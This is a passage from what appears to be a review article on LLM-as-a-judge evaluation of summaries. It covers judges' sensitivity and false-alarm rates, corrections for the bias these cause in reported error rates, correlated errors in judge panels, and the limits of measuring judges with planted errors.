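|---|---|---|---|
| Are the unaltered facts preserved? | 0.52, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.54 |
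| Is the certainty right? | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Is anything invented? | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Does the summary reflect the edits? | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.39 | 0.53 |

GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, as Paschali and colleagues conclude, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was accurate. The first three questions each have two possible answers. If two raters each gave one answer at random with probability *p*, the F1 would be about *p* for that answer and 1 − *p* for the other, for an average of 0.50. The radiologists scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on these questions, so their agreement was close to chance. Agreement was clear only on the question about edits, which has three possible answers and a chance level of about 0.33. For that question, the radiologists had a list of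 the altered terms.

The study also reports how often planted changes did not appear in the summary. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was 23.7% for anatomical terms, 22.3% for expressions of certainty and 8.1% for names of diseases. A program counted a change as missing if GPT-5, the judge, didn't list it among the differences between the two summaries. GPT-5 may therefore have overlooked some changes that did appear.

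Others may be omissions. In one case, the researchers changed "mild" enlargement of some lymph nodes to "marked", and Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary said only that the nodes were enlarged. The altered report supports that statement, but the patient would not learn from the summary how severe the enlargement was.

### Faults that judges and fixed rules catch

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in records of AI agents retrieving test results and ordering treatment. A simple program caught some faults that the judges missed, and the judges caught some that the program missed. The detection rates don't carry over to summary checking, because the judges were checking records of actions rather than summaries.

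A majority vote of six open models caught 87% of the faults, and a program with fixed rules caught 71%. The vote caught every wrong medical code, while the program caught none. The program did better on values that the agent had misreported, catching 70% of them compared with the vote's 35%. Together they caught 97%. Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct records, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the program raises false alarms.

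In some of the misses, the judge noticed the error but still called the record safe. Ghafouri read 40 incorrect "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge's explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

### Specialist and general judges

Medical training did not make MedGemma a better judge. Ghafouri's comparison is the fairest because it compares MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general model of the same size (27 billion parameters). MedGemma caught 78% of the faults and Gemma 3 caught 85%, and both had a false-alarm rate of 3%. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five judges caught.

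MedGemma also did badly on errors that experts had marked in German letters to cancer patients. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models. Detection rates ranged from 13% for MedGemma to 90% for a version of Qwen3, both with a prompt that spelled out rules. That Qwen3 model is almost nine times as large as MedGemma, and it had the lowest overall agreement with the experts on this task, probably because it flagged too much. The comparison is therefore less informative than Ghafouri's.

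Training a model specifically to judge has produced more encouraging results than training it on medicine. *MedVAL* (2025) describes a method for training models to check medical text against its source and assign one of four risk levels. It reports that, on 840 texts that 12 physicians had assessed, the trained models identified unsafe text almost as reliably as physicians.

Such training may not transfer to other kinds of report. Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on examples from RaTE-Eval, and its scores for new reports from that collection correlated at 0.58 with the experts' scores. The best untrained judge with the basic VERT prompt reached 0.46. On RadEval's chest X-rays, the trained model's correlation fell to 0.19, about half the 0.37 that GPT-4.1 mini reached without training for the task.

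## How missed errors distort reported figures, and what can be corrected

The share of summaries a judge flags leaves out the errors it missed and includes its false alarms, yet many users take this share for the summariser's error rate. If they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work out how far off the figure is and sometimes correct it.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

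Let p be the share of summaries that contain an error, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share s of the wrong summaries and a share f of the accurate ones, so the reported error rate is

ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose a judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.1 checks 1,000 summaries from each of two systems, whose true error rates are 10% and 6%.

| | First system | Second system |
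|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 36 |
| Accurate summaries | 900 | 940 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 94 |
| Reported error rate | 15% | 13% |
| Share of flagged summaries that contain an error | 40% | 28% |

The judge misses 40% of the errors, but both reported rates are still too high because its false alarms outnumber the errors it misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this bias changes direction at a fixed true error rate, which is p = f/(f + 1 − s) in the notation used here, or 20% for this judge. The judge overstates error rates below 20% and understates those above. A high reported rate therefore doesn't show that a judge catches most errors.

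The judge also makes the two systems look more alike. The second system makes 40% fewer errors than the first but appears to make only 13% fewer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the reported difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by s − f. Here s − f is 0.5, so a gap of four percentage points shrinks to two. A smaller gap takes more data to detect. An 80% chance of finding the difference with a 5% significance test would require about 720 summaries from each system with a perfect judge, and about 4,700 with this one.

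Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy because it rises with s − f, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In one of their examples, errors occur in 8.3% of the test items. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A preserves more of any true difference between systems (0.61 of it, against 0.49). This is a good argument against plain accuracy, but s − f isn't all that matters when errors are rare, because false alarms add noise. To tell true error rates of 10% and 6% apart with the same statistical test, A would need about 4,200 summaries per system and B about 4,300, so the two judges are almost equally useful for this comparison.

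### Correcting the reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

For the first system this is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.5, or 10%, and for the second (0.13 − 0.10)/0.5, or 6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

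The correction works only if the judge flags wrong summaries more often than accurate ones, and if s and f are the same on the summaries being counted as on those used to measure them. It also needs precise values of s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on a few labels. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different peer reviews were similar, and the researchers measured its rates on 164 pairs they had labelled. It recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (s = 0.871) and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94 (f = 0.032). The researchers then used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. But with only 3 errors in 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so all of that 5% could be false alarms. The researchers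 allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied rates, and they state that they assume the rates are constant.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If r is the reported rate over n summaries, and the experimenter measured s on a wrong summaries and f on b accurate ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

√[r(1 − r)/n + p²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/b] / (s − f)

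For the first system, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points if the judge's rates are measured on 100 accurate summaries and 100 with errors. The 95% interval around the corrected 10% runs from zero to about 22%. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because most summaries are accurate and a small mistake in estimating that rate affects all of them. Using 1,000 accurate summaries instead of 100 narrows the margin of error from 12 points to 6. When errors are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into accurate summaries.

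It may be better to use human labels alone. A person who labels 200 randomly chosen summaries from the first system without mistakes can estimate its error rate to within about four points, whereas using the same number of labels to correct the judge gave a margin of 12 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can check unlimited text for free. At a true error rate of 10%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to beat human labels alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5's plain verdicts on SummEdits had 76% sensitivity and 91% specificity. When Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier set. The case for a judge is stronger when its sensitivity and specificity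 can be measured without much human labelling, which is one advantage of planted errors.

### When one system's errors are subtler

A more serious problem arises when the judge's sensitivity differs between systems. Suppose system A mostly swaps names, an error the judge catches 90% of the time, while system B merges facts wrongly, an error the judge catches 30% of the time. The judge's false-alarm rate is 10% for both systems.

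| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 6% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reported error rate | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| Corrected with s = 0.6 for both | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Corrected with each system's own s | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The worse system looks better by 2.8 points, and correcting both figures with the average sensitivity doubles this false gap to 5.6 points. Such a correction can never fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number.

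Gaps in sensitivity this large do occur. In TofuEval, GPT-4 missed 69% of wrong summaries about the main topics of interviews but 30% of those about marginal topics, mostly because the two groups contained different kinds of errors. A newer summariser that no longer makes crude mistakes could easily be in system B's position.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data, though with exam questions rather than summaries. Two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09), but did better with Qwen's (0.38). The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

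| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both systems with the same judge error rates made a wrong estimate worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each system removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from human labels on a sample of each system's answers, then adjusts the result by the difference between the judge's average on all the answers and its average on that sample. It gives the judge less weight when the judge is poor, so its estimates worsen only gradually as the judge gets worse, but it still overestimated Gemma's lead threefold.

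Fiedler recommends that researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, with intervals, and make weaker claims when these rates differ between systems. His mathematics results show that this check isn't sufficient. The two models had almost equal true accuracy, and the judge's rates did not differ significantly between them, but applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, a gap that appeared reliable.

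### How comparisons of real systems go wrong

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured these distortions on the labelled statements in LLM-AggreFact. They compared two prompted judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with three trained MiniCheck models. They divided the collection into 14 datasets, 12 of which contain text from several systems.

An evaluator's balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether it will overstate or understate a system's error rate. On TofuEval's interviews, all five evaluators had a balanced accuracy of 68 to 72%, but three understated the systems' error rates and two overstated them. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 percentage points too low for single sentences and up to 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. On RAGTruth, the evaluators mostly overstated the rates.

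For eight datasets with six systems each, they checked whether each evaluator and the human labels agreed on which pairs of systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and the best MiniCheck model 20%. No evaluator rated a system significantly better than another when the human labels rated it significantly worse. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because most of the systems were too similar, and the samples too small, for the human labels to separate them. The mistakes they did find could still lead a developer to discard a real improvement or announce one that doesn't exist.

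Their results also suggest that a judge's rates vary between systems. On recent news articles in RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of large ones by 0.8. If s and f were constant, the overstatement should shrink as the true error rate rises, so it should have been smaller for the small models, which presumably made more errors. Word overlap with the source may be one reason for the variation. In the summarisation datasets, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported statements that shared most of their word pairs with the source, and they were more likely to reject accurate statements that shared few. A summariser that copies heavily would therefore tend to look better than one that paraphrases, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

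Godbole and Jia then tested the correction by measuring the best MiniCheck model's rates on one system's text and using them to correct its estimates for the other five systems. They also tried moving the model's cut-off until its estimate for the first system was right. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for the four parts of RAGTruth.

| Source material | No correction | Correction formula | Adjusted cut-off |
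|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Passages from web searches | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four. It did worst when the rates came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest errors. The average error on CNN/DailyMail then reached 65.6 points, because a handful of wrong statements is too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. Adjusting the cut-off helped every time, but it requires a judge that gives a fine-grained score rather than only a yes or no.

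### How much the usual remedies help

Since correction is so fragile, improving the judge is more useful. The simplest idea is to tell it to check carefully. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 55 conference manuscripts that contained 145 planted errors. One error changed a speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results. With an ordinary request for a review, the models reported 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to verify the manuscript's claims raised this to only 22.2%.

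The gain is real but probably overstates how well the instruction works. The instruction told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions of figures with the figures themselves, which is where Alharbi had planted many of the errors. The models also received it only with corrupted manuscripts, so the study can't show whether it caused more false alarms. An open-ended review is a harder setting than a direct question about accuracy, so the low rates don't carry over to summary checking. However, a model judging summaries may also need to be told to check facts at all.

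Supplying the source helped far more in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, raising balanced accuracy from under 0.6 to nearly 0.8. Claim-splitting pipelines track the amount of error in a text more closely than single ratings do, and averaging over several wordings of a prompt makes ratings steadier. Neither method reliably reveals a small error that the judge would otherwise miss.

Training a model on planted errors improves its score on errors of the same kind. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models in each of three settings, using 5,000 examples per setting, half accurate and half corrupted. Both models improved on new examples made the same way, but their performance fell on English texts and agent records from other collections.

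Another common remedy is a panel of judges that votes. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is known. They summarised the overlap between judges' errors as an effective number of independent judges,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

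where n is the size of the panel and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. For six frontier models ρ was 0.44, so the panel was worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
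| The same six and five small open models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time. The actual panel reached 93.3%, barely better than a single judge. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, because their errors correlated about as strongly as those of the three Gemini models. On a second dataset, about response safety, the first panel's majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for its average member.

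Hossain and colleagues note that the effective number measures how much information the votes give about the average error rate, not how accurate a majority will be. Adding the five weak models doubled it, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the best three. The models were also choosing between responses, which differs from checking a summary. The result still fits Thorat and colleagues' finding with SummExecEdit, where 22 models all accepted the same 60 wrong summaries, which means no vote among those models could have caught them.

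Hossain and colleagues also warn against treating each vote as a separate observation. With ten small judges and 100 test items, that mistake produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each item once found none.

### Measuring a judge on one's own material

Published rates come from other documents, prompts and summarisers, so a user who wants s and f needs to measure them. Planted errors make this affordable. Gharsallah and colleagues argue that having a language model write the errors makes their method cheap to repeat on any new set of questions with known answers, and the same approach works for summaries:

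1. Make minimal pairs and harmless edits from accurate summaries by each system under comparison, covering the kinds of error that matter to the reader, and check the edits by hand.
2. Run the judge on every version separately, with the prompt, source and settings that it will have in ordinary use.
3. Calculate s for each type of error and each system, and f from the originals and the harmless edits, with intervals.
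4. Read the apparent false alarms.

The last step matters because an original may contain a real error that nobody noticed. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against retrieved passages, has a separate category for these cases, in which the answer avoids the planted falsehood but the judge correctly flags something else. Counting these correct flags as false alarms makes f too high, and the correction then removes too much. Suppose the true f is 0.07 but the user measures 0.10. With s = 0.6, a system with a true error rate of 10% has a reported rate of 12.3% and a corrected rate of 4.6%.

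It is also prudent to use different models to write the errors and to judge them. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) calls using the same model for both a critical problem. The danger may be smaller for simple edits. Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in radiology reports and noticed no particular advantage for GPT-4.1 in finding them.

A label such as "subtle" is a poor guide to how hard an error is to catch, so the only way to find out which errors a judge misses is to run it. In Qiu and colleagues' collection, 14 models caught an average of 88% of the errors meant to be obvious, 77% of the moderate ones and 82% of the subtle ones.

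### Why the measured rates may not hold

Rates measured this way may not carry over to real summaries, because summarisers make a different mix of errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) extends this warning to errors that models make when researchers make the task difficult, for example by withholding the context needed to answer a question.

Planted errors do seem useful for choosing between judges. Qiu and colleagues compared 14 models' accuracy on planted errors with their accuracy on 400 texts from collections of errors that models had mostly made on their own. The correlation was 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. However, a high correlation is easier to get when some judges are much better than others, and these ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges also had no source to check against. For records of AI agents at work, the correlation was only 0.17. *LLM as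 a Meta-Judge* reports correlations above 0.9 between evaluation metrics' performance on artificially damaged answers and their agreement with people, but lower correlations for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa.

Even if judges' sensitivities to planted and natural errors are highly correlated, the rates can differ. If every judge caught natural errors at exactly half the rate of planted ones, the correlation would be perfect, but using the planted-error rate for natural errors would overstate each judge's sensitivity by a factor of two. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives some evidence of a gap in that direction. It planted contradictions in scientific papers, and every AI reviewing system it tested did worse on real mistakes. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, which may have made those easier to detect.

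If the planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the corrected rate comes out too low. Suppose a judge catches 60% of planted errors but 40% of natural ones, and its false-positive rate f is 0.1. A system with a true error rate of 10% then has a reported rate of 13%. The correction lowers this to 6%, which is further from the true rate than the raw figure.

The remedy is to have a person read some real summaries, including ones that the judge passed. For the first system in the opening example, with a reported rate of 15%, a person might read 100 flagged summaries and find 40 wrong, then read 100 passed ones and find 5 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 10%. This estimate requires no assumption about planted errors. Its margin of error is about four percentage points, similar to that from reading 200 summaries chosen at random, but the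 flagged sample also shows whether the judge is flagging the right things.
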